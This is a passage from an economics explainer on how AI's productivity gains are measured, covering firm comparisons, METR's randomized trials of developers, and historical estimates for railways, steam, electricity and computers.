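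Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used earnings calls from 13,331 listed firms worldwide between 2010 and 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had described its own use of AI in two quarterly calls in a row. Adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms, so Rice and Guerrini paired 1,296 of them with non-adopters in the same sector that had similar size, profits and past growth.

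Over the whole period, adoption made no clear difference to growth in revenue per employee. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, revenue per employee grew about 1.4 points a year more slowly at adopters than at their matched firms, but afterwards it grew about 1.6 points faster, though the later estimate is only marginally significant. Employment at adopters grew 0.7 points a year more slowly in the later period, which accounts for nearly half of the gain in revenue per employee.

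The change of sign could mean that AI tools improved, or that firms need a few years to benefit from any tool. The later period includes both new adopters and firms that had started years before, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

Matching removes only the differences that researchers can see. A company may announce an AI programme in the same quarter as a restructuring it had planned for other reasons, and its revenue per employee would then rise whether or not the AI worked. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge this, and also that talking about AI on a call is not the same as using it. Their sample also leaves out unlisted firms, which include most small businesses.

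### Comparing more and less exposed work

Researchers can also ignore who adopted AI and sort industries or occupations by their exposure to it, meaning how much of their work it could do. They then compare how the more and less exposed groups changed after the tools arrived. This avoids the most serious part of the selection problem, because a good year doesn't make an occupation more exposed to AI. Researchers must still assume that nothing else affected the more exposed group differently at the same time.

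The best-known recent example is a 2025 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, based on records from the payroll company ADP. According to Wells's summary in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (2026), employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16% relative to experienced workers.

Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, which could also explain a fall. Comparing young and experienced workers in the same occupation controls for anything that affected both equally, but a hiring freeze affects young people first, whatever its cause. Wells also describes a study of 62 million US workers' résumés by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting AI had reduced junior staff mainly by hiring fewer of them.

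The ADP result is about jobs, not output. The exposed firms may have produced as much with fewer junior workers, or they may have produced less. The same design has been less informative so far when applied to output, because the most exposed US industries already had faster productivity growth before generative AI.

Researchers can test the design on simulated data. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) describes simulated firms whose decision to adopt AI depends partly on hidden good or bad luck, and some of which fail. The simulation calculates each firm's results with and without AI, so researchers can check whether their method finds the true effect. Real firms may differ from the simulated ones in ways nobody thought to include.

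Even a perfect comparison between groups doesn't give a national total. Suppose AI raised productivity by 2 percentage points more in exposed industries than in others. The gains could be 3% in exposed industries and 1% elsewhere, or 2% and zero, or there could be no gain in exposed industries and a 2% loss elsewhere. With half the economy in each group, the national effect would be 2%, 1% or −1%. Comparisons of adopters with non-adopters have the same limitation, so economists usually estimate the total with a model of the whole economy.

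### Developers who thought they were faster

Surveys seem not to need a comparison group, because each person estimates how the work would have gone without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of such estimates in a METR trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* studied 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, splitting work into more pieces could not inflate the result, as it can in studies that count code changes. When AI was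 allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Estimate | Time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The measured times also came from the programmers, who noted how long they had spent on each task. They were good at judging how long tasks took, and even their advance forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made by about 40 percentage points.

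Screen recordings show that with AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects had over a million lines of code on average, and the programmers knew them so well that AI had little to add. Becker and colleagues think that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code could have gained a lot.

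The slowdown is uncertain, with a range of 2% to 39%. The trial also had only 16 people, using early-2025 tools, so it would be wrong to subtract 40 points from every survey answer about AI. But the trial is good evidence that people can use a tool for months and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

Later survey answers give more reason for caution. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, probably because AI makes it easy to do things that matter less. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains.

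#### A comparison group that wouldn't work without AI

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, but METR believes the true saving was probably larger than these figures.

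Fewer programmers were now willing to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join, probably those who expected to gain most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

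Suppose a programmer has ten four-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save her 10 hours out of 40, or 25%. If she keeps three of the five that AI speeds up out of the study, the researchers see a saving of 4 hours out of 28 on the remaining seven tasks, or 14%. The coin toss can't correct this, because she chose which tasks to leave out before it.

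Other problems arose after randomization. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Other programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and could no longer say how long each task had taken.

METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, and assigning tasks instead of letting participants choose them. It could also assign each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, but then even more people might refuse to take part. All of these designs get harder to run as the tools improve, because the comparison group gives up more by working without them.

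Epoch AI tried to estimate the gain without a comparison group. It had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to do the work of 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By these estimates, on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors did work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

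### When the parts work only together

All these designs aim to separate AI from everything else. In some firms that can't be done even with perfect data, because AI produces a gain only in combination with something else. The tax firm whose drafting became ten times as fast is an example. Its weekly output depended on whether it also moved 41 of its 50 drafters to checking:

| Returns a week | Everyone keeps the same job | 41 drafters move to checking |
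|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 180 |
| With AI | 1,000 | 1,800 |

The firm gained 800 returns a week by buying AI and moving staff. If it bought AI first, AI added nothing and the move added 800. If it moved the staff first, the move reduced output by 820 and AI then added 1,620. Both descriptions are correct. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, averages each change's contribution over the possible orders. It credits AI with 810 returns and the move with −10, although the firm would have gained nothing without the move. The rule divides credit consistently, but there is no true share for it to measure.

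Researchers can still measure the effect of adding one part to the others. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a ten-week trial with 515 fast-growing startups. Every startup received AI models, credits to use them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

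The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The revenue ratio is less dramatic than it sounds because some of these firms were tiny. One went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme. The gains were concentrated among the most successful startups, and the trial doesn't show how many of the new customers came from competitors.

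Since both groups had AI, the 1.9 measures what ideas for using AI are worth to a firm that already has it. It is neither the effect of AI nor the effect of reorganising alone. Filling all four cells of the table would require startups that reorganised around AI without having it, which makes no sense.

Analysts therefore tend to report one of three other things. Some report the effect of access to AI in a firm that otherwise stays the same, as at Alibaba. Others compare the effect of the whole package with its cost. Still others use growth accounting, which credits each input in proportion to its cost and leaves the rest of the gain unexplained.

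The package can cost much more than the tool. Wells reports Brynjolfsson's estimate that firms tend to spend $9 or $10 on training, new processes and other intangible investments for every $1 they invest in technology. If that held for the tax firm's $36,000 of subscriptions, the firm would spend another $324,000 to $360,000 on these investments. Saving $240,000 of time a year, it would need more than a year and a half to break even.

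The ratio comes from past investment in equipment and software, and it may be lower for a chatbot that staff can use on the first day.

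## How steam, railways and electricity were measured

Economists who expect AI's gains to arrive late often point to steam and electricity, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Nobody measured those delays as they happened. Governments began publishing regular national income estimates only in the 1930s, and according to an opinion article in the Gulf Times, Victorians learned more about steam power and railways from the novels of Charles Dickens and George Eliot than from official statistics. Much later, economic historians produced the estimates that people quote today, using methods that researchers now apply to AI.

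### Railways and the cost of doing without them

Until the 1960s, historians took it as self-evident that railways had transformed the economies that built them. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a survey of the method, notes that nobody had put a figure on their value before the American economic historian Robert Fogel did so. Fogel asked how much more it would have cost to ship the same goods between the same places in 1890 without railways. The extra cost is the *social saving*:

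social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × quantity after the change

If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. Records of costs are rare, so historians normally use prices and assume that competition kept prices close to costs.

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Fogel first estimated how much railways saved on shipping farm goods. The saving was 0.6% of gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP, for long hauls from the Midwest to the East and South. It was 2.8% for shorter hauls within regions, according to a review of the book by the economic historian Lance Davis. Fogel's upper limit for the total saving was 4.7% of GNP, which included a rough allowance for other freight but left out passengers.

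Davis says that without railways, Americans would have reached their January 1890 income three months later, by the end of March. That delay fits the loss from long hauls alone better than the full 4.7%, which was more than a year's growth at the 1890s rate of about 4% a year.

The result is small because the United States had canals. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving from railways would have exceeded a third of national income. Fogel used detailed maps to work out where engineers could have dug another 5,000 miles of canals. Together with better roads, these would have cut the saving on the shorter hauls to about 1% of GNP. Later researchers put the saving from railways at roughly 20% to 40% of national income in Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals.

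An estimate of AI's value also depends on what AI is compared with. Without a chatbot, the tax firm's staff would still have tax software and a search engine, so comparing AI with work done by hand would overstate the gain.

#### Goods that would not have moved

Some freight existed only because of the railway. In parts of Kansas and Nebraska, hauling a crop by wagon would have cost more than the crop was worth, so farmers would not have grown it there. Counting the full cost of hauling it by wagon therefore overstates the loss from not having railways. Fogel made a second estimate based on how much value farmland would have lost, which reduced the figure from 2.8% to 2.1%.

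Social saving overstates the gain in consumer surplus by more when a price falls a long way and people buy much more in response. Leunig uses James Foreman-Peck's estimate that by 1865 railways had cut the cost of passenger travel in England and Wales to at most an eighth of the stagecoach fare. Given how strongly travellers responded, the social saving would be 4.5 times the gain in consumer surplus.

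Anthropic's estimates of time saved have the same weakness, because they value work done with AI at what it would have cost without AI. They include reports that nobody would have paid an analyst to write, just as the railway estimates included crops that nobody would have sent by wagon.

#### Changes that the railway set off

The opposite objection is that Fogel's method leaves out what cheap transport made possible. The economist Paul David argued in 1969 that if larger factories had lower costs, railways would have cut costs throughout industry by widening markets, and that the total benefit could be ten times the social saving. David gave no examples, but Leunig suggests the retailer Sears, whose 786-page mail-order catalogue of 1897 depended on fast, reliable delivery.

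A December 2019 working paper, reported by ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, estimates that GDP would have been 24.8% lower in 1890 without railways, a much larger figure than Fogel's. Fogel's method assumes that labour and materials were already earning about as much as they could wherever they were. The later researchers found that manufacturing in many counties was inefficiently small, so when railways let it expand, its revenue rose by more than its costs. The size of the gain therefore depends on how inefficient the economy already was, which is hard to measure for the 1860s.

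Even historians who used Fogel's method disagreed. Albert Fishlow, working at the same time, produced an estimate for 1890 about twice Fogel's. Leunig regards both estimates as legitimate, because nobody can observe what transport by canal and wagon would have cost without railways.

### Steam, period by period

A saving for a single year doesn't show when a technology mattered most. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to follow steam in Britain from 1760 to 1910. The calculation adds the effect of having more steam power per worker to the effect of steam power getting cheaper:

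contribution to annual growth ≈ (steam engines' share of national income × growth in steam horsepower per worker) + (social saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of GDP ÷ number of years)

Between 1870 and 1910, for example, income from steam engines was 2.2% of national income and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.09 percentage points to annual growth. The yearly cost of one horsepower also fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the yearly saving was £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that adds 0.05 points to annual growth, for a total of 0.14.

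Crafts treated railways, which at first ran entirely on steam, in the same way. The table gives contributions to labour productivity growth in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

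Steam's largest contribution came at least 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. The abstract of the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the gap at about a hundred years. Even at its peak, steam added less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

The delay occurred because early engines burned a lot of coal and water wheels were cheap. A unit of power took about 30 pounds of coal before Watt, 12.5 pounds with a Watt engine, 5 pounds with the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century and 2 pounds by the early 20th. Steam supplied only as much power as water in 1830 and nine times as much in 1870, when mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power.

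Railways contributed sooner, but at first mainly through their construction. Adding capital accounted for 0.14 of the 0.16 points for 1830 to 1850, and improvements in railways' productivity became a large part of their contribution only in the next two decades. Growth accounting credits railways with the growth from that early capital even if investors would otherwise have put the money into something else useful, so Crafts warns that the method doesn't show how much slower growth would have been without steam. The same caution applies to growth credited to AI data centres.

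G. N. von Tunzelmann's *Steam Power and British Industrialization to 1860* (1978) uses the social-saving method to estimate that all the steam engines in Britain were worth about 0.2% of GDP in 1800, with Watt's improvements accounting for half. Crafts's social saving from cheaper steam power between 1760 and 1800 is also 0.2%, but it is most comparable to the 0.1% for Watt's improvements, since both measure the gain over older engines. The estimates are not independent, because Crafts took most of the early costs from von Tunzelmann. But even a figure several times larger would leave steam a minor part of the economy in 1800. By comparison, Dan Bogart estimated that toll roads saved Britain at least 1.65% of national income in 1815.

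The figures for 1800 to 1830 are the weakest, because records of horsepower are thin for those years and Crafts assumed that steam power did not get cheaper. The accounts also leave out spillovers, the gains from steam that other industries received but did not pay for. Von Tunzelmann found that inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, so early spillovers were probably small. Spillovers may have been larger after 1850, when better engines gave factories smoother power. Including them would probably increase steam's total contribution without moving its peak earlier.

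### Electricity and the factory floor

Paul David applied the lesson to computers in *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) and in a better-known 1990 article. He argued that electricity had also seemed to do little for productivity for decades, because factories had to change before they could benefit from it.

The historical evidence comes largely from Warren Devine, an energy researcher. Devine's first study, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the horsepower of machines in US factories and indexes of factory productivity. The growth rates below are calculated from these figures.

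| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Annual growth in output per hour, previous decade | Annual growth in output per unit of capital, previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4% | −1.0% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% | −1.6% |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% | −1.9% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% | 4.3% |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose from almost nothing to more than half in 30 years. Growth in output per hour gradually slowed over that period, and then productivity rose sharply.

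#### Shafts, belts and separate motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam-powered factory worked. One engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. Managers had to put machines in rows beneath the shafts rather than in the order of the work.

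Factories began using electric motors in 1883, and at first most owners just replaced the steam engine with a motor. At one Connecticut textile mill in the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This was reasonable because the shafts and belts still worked and only the power source had to change. Giving each machine its own motor cost more, since each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's peak load. Their combined capacity had to be five to seven times that of one shared motor.

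Some owners then divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so this saved less than 1% of total costs.

The larger gain came from *unit drive*, a motor on every machine. With the shafts gone, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, move them without stopping the others and run cranes overhead. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, reported that factories often produced 20% to 30% more with the same workers, machines and floor space. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and owners disappointed by their motors were less likely to report their results at engineering meetings. His figure is therefore better evidence of what the best factories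 achieved than of the average.

Most existing factories were still usable, so replacing them wasn't worth the cost. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that cheap electricity arrived only after 1914, when large power stations began to serve whole regions. In the 1920s, businesses invested heavily and built new factories around unit drive. Growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity rose from 0.2% a year in 1909–1919 to 5.3% in 1919–1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which is consistent with a shared cause.

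#### How much of the surge was electricity?

David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to hire more carefully and use workers better. Ford's moving assembly line also spread in those years, and although electric motors suited it, it was a separate invention. Leunig calculates that the fall in the price of the Model T between 1909 and 1916 was worth about 1% of US GDP in 1916 alone.

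Productivity growth sped up in Britain and Japan as well as America, which suggests that electricity mattered, but the size of the gain depended on labour markets, schools and management. Britain's factories had electrified about as far as America's by the end of the 1930s, yet their total factor productivity grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. Japan's grew by 4.3% a year in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that the First World War delayed the reorganisation of American factories, which would make the speed-up of the 1920s look more abrupt.

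Most of this evidence is industry averages. Comparing individual factories with and without motors would give stronger evidence, but the original census records of manufacturers have been lost. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) reconstructs some of the factory-level detail from reports that North Carolina's labour department published between 1905 and 1926.

### What suppliers' sales would have shown

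Rearranging Fogel's formula connects the social saving to the suppliers' revenue:

social saving = suppliers' sales × (old cost ÷ new price − 1)

The tax firm pays its vendor $36,000 for help that saves $240,000 of working time. The old cost is 6.7 times the new price, so the formula gives a social saving of $204,000. The gain depends on both sales and what the next-best way of doing the work would have cost.

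The available data allow a rough comparison for each technology.

| Technology | What users paid | Later estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, Britain, late 18th century | About 0.1% of national income | 0.2% of GDP |
| Railways, Britain, 1860s | About 4% of GDP | 4.1% of GDP, for freight alone |
| Railway freight, United States, 1890 | About 6% of GNP | 4.7% of GNP (Fogel) to 24.8% of GDP (2019 working paper) |
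| Power in US factories, around 1900 | 0.5% to 3% of production costs | 20% to 30% more output in factories that reported gains |

The first figure for steam is Crafts's estimate of the income from the engines, excluding coal. The American railway figure comes from 80 billion ton-miles of freight at 0.92 cents each, or about $740 million, in an economy of roughly $12 billion.

For steam and railways, sales were close to the social saving, partly because both did an existing job at perhaps half the cost. When a price halves, the saving on each unit equals the new price, so the total saving equals sales. For electricity, factories' spending on power was a small fraction of what the best of them gained, because most of the gain came from rearranging the building.

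Early sales were also a poor guide to steam's later contribution. Steam's 0.1% share of income in 1800 was an accurate measure of its contribution that year, but a forecast based on it would have badly underestimated steam's contribution in 1860. The share would have been just as small in 1800 if steam had never improved afterwards. Similarly, we can't predict AI's contribution in 2040 from its tiny share of world GDP today.

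### Is AI like electricity?

Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, thinks AI could follow the same path. In *The AI Moment* (Daly, 2026), she describes a bank that uses AI to review loan documents but otherwise handles applications as before. She compares this to putting an electric motor in a steam-powered factory and leaving the floor unchanged.

AI will probably spread faster than electric motors did, because firms can use it on computers they already have, without a new building. The closest equivalent to motors' share of factory power is the share of work that involves AI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues put this at 1.4% in the United States in mid-2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. If motors spread at a steady rate in the 1890s, they reached 1.4% of factory power around 1895, about 12 years after their first use in a factory, so AI has spread about three times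 as fast.

AI's price has also fallen much faster than steam's. The real cost of steam power fell by at most about 3.5% a year in any of Crafts's periods, whereas the lowest estimate for AI is 38.5% a year at a fixed level of capability. Like electric motors, AI doesn't require a large fixed investment. In Japan, small weaving workshops earned as high a return on electric motors as large mills did, though many workshops had been unable to afford steam engines. A tax preparer working alone pays the same $30 a month for a chatbot as a large firm pays per employee.

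The main reason to expect a delay is the way companies are organised. Job descriptions, approval rules and old software are a company's equivalent of shafts and belts, and they still work well enough to keep. The software company studied by He and colleagues gained far more from AI in its newer code projects than in its older ones, much as new factories gained more from motors than old ones did. Factories gave up their shafts only when they were building anyway, and nothing forces a bank to redesign its loan department at any particular time.

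Sceptics similarly doubted David's comparison of electricity with computers, arguing that the two had little in common. David later replied with more evidence that they were alike. The dispute is hard to settle because there is only one history of each technology to compare.

#### When to start the clock

The length of the delay depends on which invention it is counted from. Daly counts nearly a century from the discoveries of Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry in the 1830s to electricity's effect on productivity, while Crafts counts about 40 years from the first commercial power stations. Daly dates AI's foundations to the 1940s and 1950s, so AI is about 70 years old by that count and four years old counting from ChatGPT.

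Adding electricity's 40 years to ChatGPT's release gives 2062, and adding its century to AI's foundations gives the 2040s or 2050s. British railways took 20 to 40 years to reach their largest contribution, which gives 2042 to 2062 if counted from ChatGPT's release. Forecasters cannot tell from this history which starting date or technology to use.

#### Only the successes are remembered

Historians study steam and electricity because they eventually mattered. Suppose that 100 new technologies each have almost no effect on productivity after ten years, and that five of them go on to transform the economy while the rest stay small or disappear. A technology picked at random in its tenth year had a 5% chance of success, but someone who studies only the five will find that they all started slowly, and may conclude that a slow start predicts success. Hydrogen airships and supersonic airliners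 also had a small share of the economy at first, and large effects never followed.

The label "general-purpose technology" has the same problem. David and Wright report a widely used definition by Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw, which requires wide scope for improvement, many uses and strong links with other technologies. These criteria are much easier to judge in hindsight. David and Wright also worry that lists of such technologies have grown so long that history may not have been long enough for that many revolutions.

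AI's prospects are better than those of a technology picked at random, because people already use it for many kinds of work and it is improving quickly. Those facts are a better argument for large future gains than the delay is, because one would expect a weak effect so far whether AI resembles electricity or turns out to be modestly useful.

The two possibilities should look different in data from individual firms before the national figures change. Crocker was collecting reports of 20% to 30% gains from reorganised factories nearly 20 years before the surge of the 1920s. If AI follows electricity, firms that reorganise their work around it should pull clearly ahead of similar firms that only add it to their existing work. If they haven't after several years, the comparison with electricity will be much harder to defend.

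## How the contribution of computers was measured

Economists began estimating how much computers added to growth while firms were still learning to use them. They made new estimates as computers spread and official figures improved, so their work shows how much such estimates can change within a few years.

In July 1987 Robert Solow, whose work underlies growth accounting, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American computing capacity grew about a hundredfold in the 1970s and 1980s, but labour productivity growth slowed from more than 3% a year in the 1960s to roughly 1% in the 1980s. Economists call this mismatch the *Solow paradox* or the *productivity paradox*. They proposed four explanations: the statistics missed the gains, firms were gaining only at one another's expense, managers were wasting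 money, or the benefits would take years to arrive. All four have returned in the debate about AI.

### A share too small to matter

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, gave a simpler answer, which was that computers were too small a part of the economy to make much difference. Their formula multiplies two numbers:

computers' contribution to annual growth = computers' share of national income × annual growth in the stock of computers

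Between 1970 and 1992 the stock of computers in US businesses grew by 27.6% a year, after adjusting for quality, but computers' share of income averaged only 0.6%. Multiplying the growth rate by the income share for each year gives an average contribution of 0.16 percentage points a year, out of total growth of 2.77%. All other capital contributed 1 point.

Firms don't record how much income their computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel calculated computers' share of income. They assumed that computers earned the same net return as other capital, 12.3% a year. Computers also lost about 24.3% of their value each year, largely because newer ones were better. So $1,000 of computers had to bring in $366 a year, compared with $154 for $1,000 of other equipment and buildings. But computers made up only about 2% of the value of all business equipment and buildings, so even that high rate produced little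 income. Much of that income went on replacing machines that had lost their value, and subtracting this cost reduced the contribution to 0.06 points.

Many people wanted to know whether computers earned a higher or lower return than other investments, and assuming an equal return settles that question in advance. Oliner and Sichel therefore tried higher returns, taken from the most favourable studies they could find, and got contributions of 0.25 to 0.38 percentage points. Adding software and the staff who ran the systems gave about 0.4 points for 1987 to 1993. None of these figures was large compared with the slowdown of the early 1970s, which had taken about 1.5 points off annual productivity growth.

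They also doubted that fast growth in computer purchases alone would bring a big pick-up in the 1990s, since the share would probably stay small. Productivity growth rose sharply soon afterwards.

### The revised estimate of 2000

Six years later, Oliner and Sichel (2000) used almost the same method in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* and concluded that information technology was the main reason for the pick-up. The contributions below are in percentage points of annual output growth.

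| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware's share of income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Annual growth in the stock of hardware | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Contribution of hardware | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Contribution of software | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Contribution of communications equipment | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| All information technology | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.08 |

The main change in the economy was that firms bought far more computers, partly to connect them to one another and to the internet. Faster growth in the stock raised hardware's contribution more than the larger share did. If the share had stayed at 1.4%, the contribution would still have reached about 0.5 points, but if growth in the stock had stayed at 17.5%, it would have reached only about 0.3.

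Labour productivity growth rose from 1.6% a year in 1991–95 to 2.7% in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel attributed 0.46 percentage points of the rise to firms using more information technology and 0.26 points to greater efficiency in making computers and their chips. Together these account for about two thirds of the rise. Oliner and Sichel inferred this efficiency gain from the fall in computer prices relative to other prices. Bontadini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI.

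#### New data and rival estimates

In October 1999 the national accounts began counting software as investment, and better consumer price indexes raised measured output growth. Oliner and Sichel also began measuring the stock of computers by the work they do instead of their resale value. Suppose a firm scraps its PCs after four years and owns one new PC and two three-year-old ones, each half as fast. The old pair does as much work this year as the new PC but would sell for only about a quarter of its price, since it has one year left instead of four. The firm owns the equivalent of 1.25 new PCs by resale value but 2 by the work they do. The 1994 paper had used resale value to calculate computers' share of income. Measuring by work would have made its estimates somewhat larger, though still small.

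The revision quickly undermined Robert Gordon's 1999 argument that computer manufacturing accounted for all of the underlying pick-up in labour productivity, with no contribution from firms that used computers. Gordon had put that pick-up, after allowing for the business cycle, at about 0.3 points. With the revised and updated figures, his estimate rose to about 0.5 points, leaving 0.2 that computer manufacturing did not explain.

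Karl Whelan, Michael Kiley, and Dale Jorgenson with Kevin Stiroh published estimates of hardware's contribution at about the same time. Their estimates differed, even though they agreed on most of the data.

| Estimate | Period | Points a year | What the researchers did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whelan | 1996–98 | 0.82 | Treated computers as fully productive until firms scrapped them |
| Oliner and Sichel | 1996–98 | 0.58 | Let computers lose some usefulness with age |
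| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 1996–98 | 0.36 | Used a broader measure of output and assumed a year's delay before new computers were useful |
| Kiley | 1985–98 | −0.27 | Subtracted the cost of the disruption that new computers cause |

Kiley expected the contribution to turn positive, at about half a percentage point a year, once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel replied that the costs of training, support and maintenance continue after a system is no longer new. The same disagreement now affects forecasts for AI, since nobody knows how much of the work of checking and managing it is temporary.

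They also estimated the contribution of online selling. They took a generous count of $135 billion of online sales in 1999, assumed that selling online used a tenth fewer resources, and got a saving of 0.2% of output, or well under 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. The result was small because online sales were still small, as with estimates based on AI vendors' sales.

### Putting a price on a better computer

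Until December 1985 the US accounts held the price index for computers at 100, so a million dollars spent on computers counted as the same quantity whatever the machines could do. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, working with IBM, then introduced quality-adjusted prices using hedonic methods, which estimate from the prices of many models how much buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory. Suppose this year's model costs $2,000, the same as last year's, but has twice the memory, and buyers normally pay 25% more for that. The new machine would have cost $2,500 at last year's prices, so the index falls by 20%.

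The economist Edward Denison pointed out that between 1973 and 1988 the new computer price index fell by 91%, while prices for business output in general rose by 138%. Relative to other prices, a computer of the same quality cost 4% as much in 1988 as in 1973.

Adjusting for falling computer prices raised recorded growth, because the same spending counted as more real output each year. US firms spent $36.5 billion on computers in 1992, about 0.6% of GDP, and prices were falling by about 18% a year, so the adjustment added roughly 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, or less after subtracting imported machines.

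The better price index also increased the measured capital of the firms that used computers. More than half of the 27.6% annual growth in the computer stock reflects falling prices. Without the price declines, the stock would have grown by about 12% a year and, with the same income share, would have contributed about 0.07 percentage points to growth instead of 0.16. For a firm whose own output is measured as before, crediting more growth to its computers leaves less for total factor productivity. A better price index can therefore lower the measured productivity of a technology's users while raising that of its producers.

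Rapid price declines also make some comparisons meaningless. In 1993, computers made up 17.8% of US business investment in equipment and buildings at 1987 prices, but only 7.6% at the prices actually paid. Depending on the base year chosen, the share could have been almost any number. For the same reason, AI output valued at 2023 prices can exceed US GDP.

#### Software and research as investment

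Before the 1999 revision, the accounts treated most software that firms bought as an intermediate input, as they now treat the tax firm's AI subscriptions. The revision counted it as investment, which added it to GDP. In the early 1990s software earned about 2% of business income. If spending on it was a similar share of output and grew by 13% a year, while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, the change added about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. It also added software to firms' capital, so part of the growth previously attributed to total factor productivity was reclassified as capital deepening.

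The national accounts began treating research as investment in 2013. This affected the level of GDP more than its growth. If research is a steady 2% of GDP, counting it makes each year's GDP about 2% larger and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

The rules for software also matter for AI because they cover programs that a firm's own staff write, which statisticians value mainly by what they cost to produce. If AI halves the hours staff need to write a program, recorded investment falls unless the price index reflects that programs have become cheaper to make. Price indexes for software have been unreliable. For spreadsheets in the late 1980s and early 1990s, one team of researchers estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 3% a year, and another estimated about 15%.

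### Gains inside firms

National figures showed little return from computers, but researchers who compared firms found large returns. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, then both at MIT, studied 367 large US companies between 1987 and 1991 and estimated how output varied with labour, computers and other capital. An extra $1,000 of computers was associated with about $810 of extra output a year, more than twice the $366 needed to break even.

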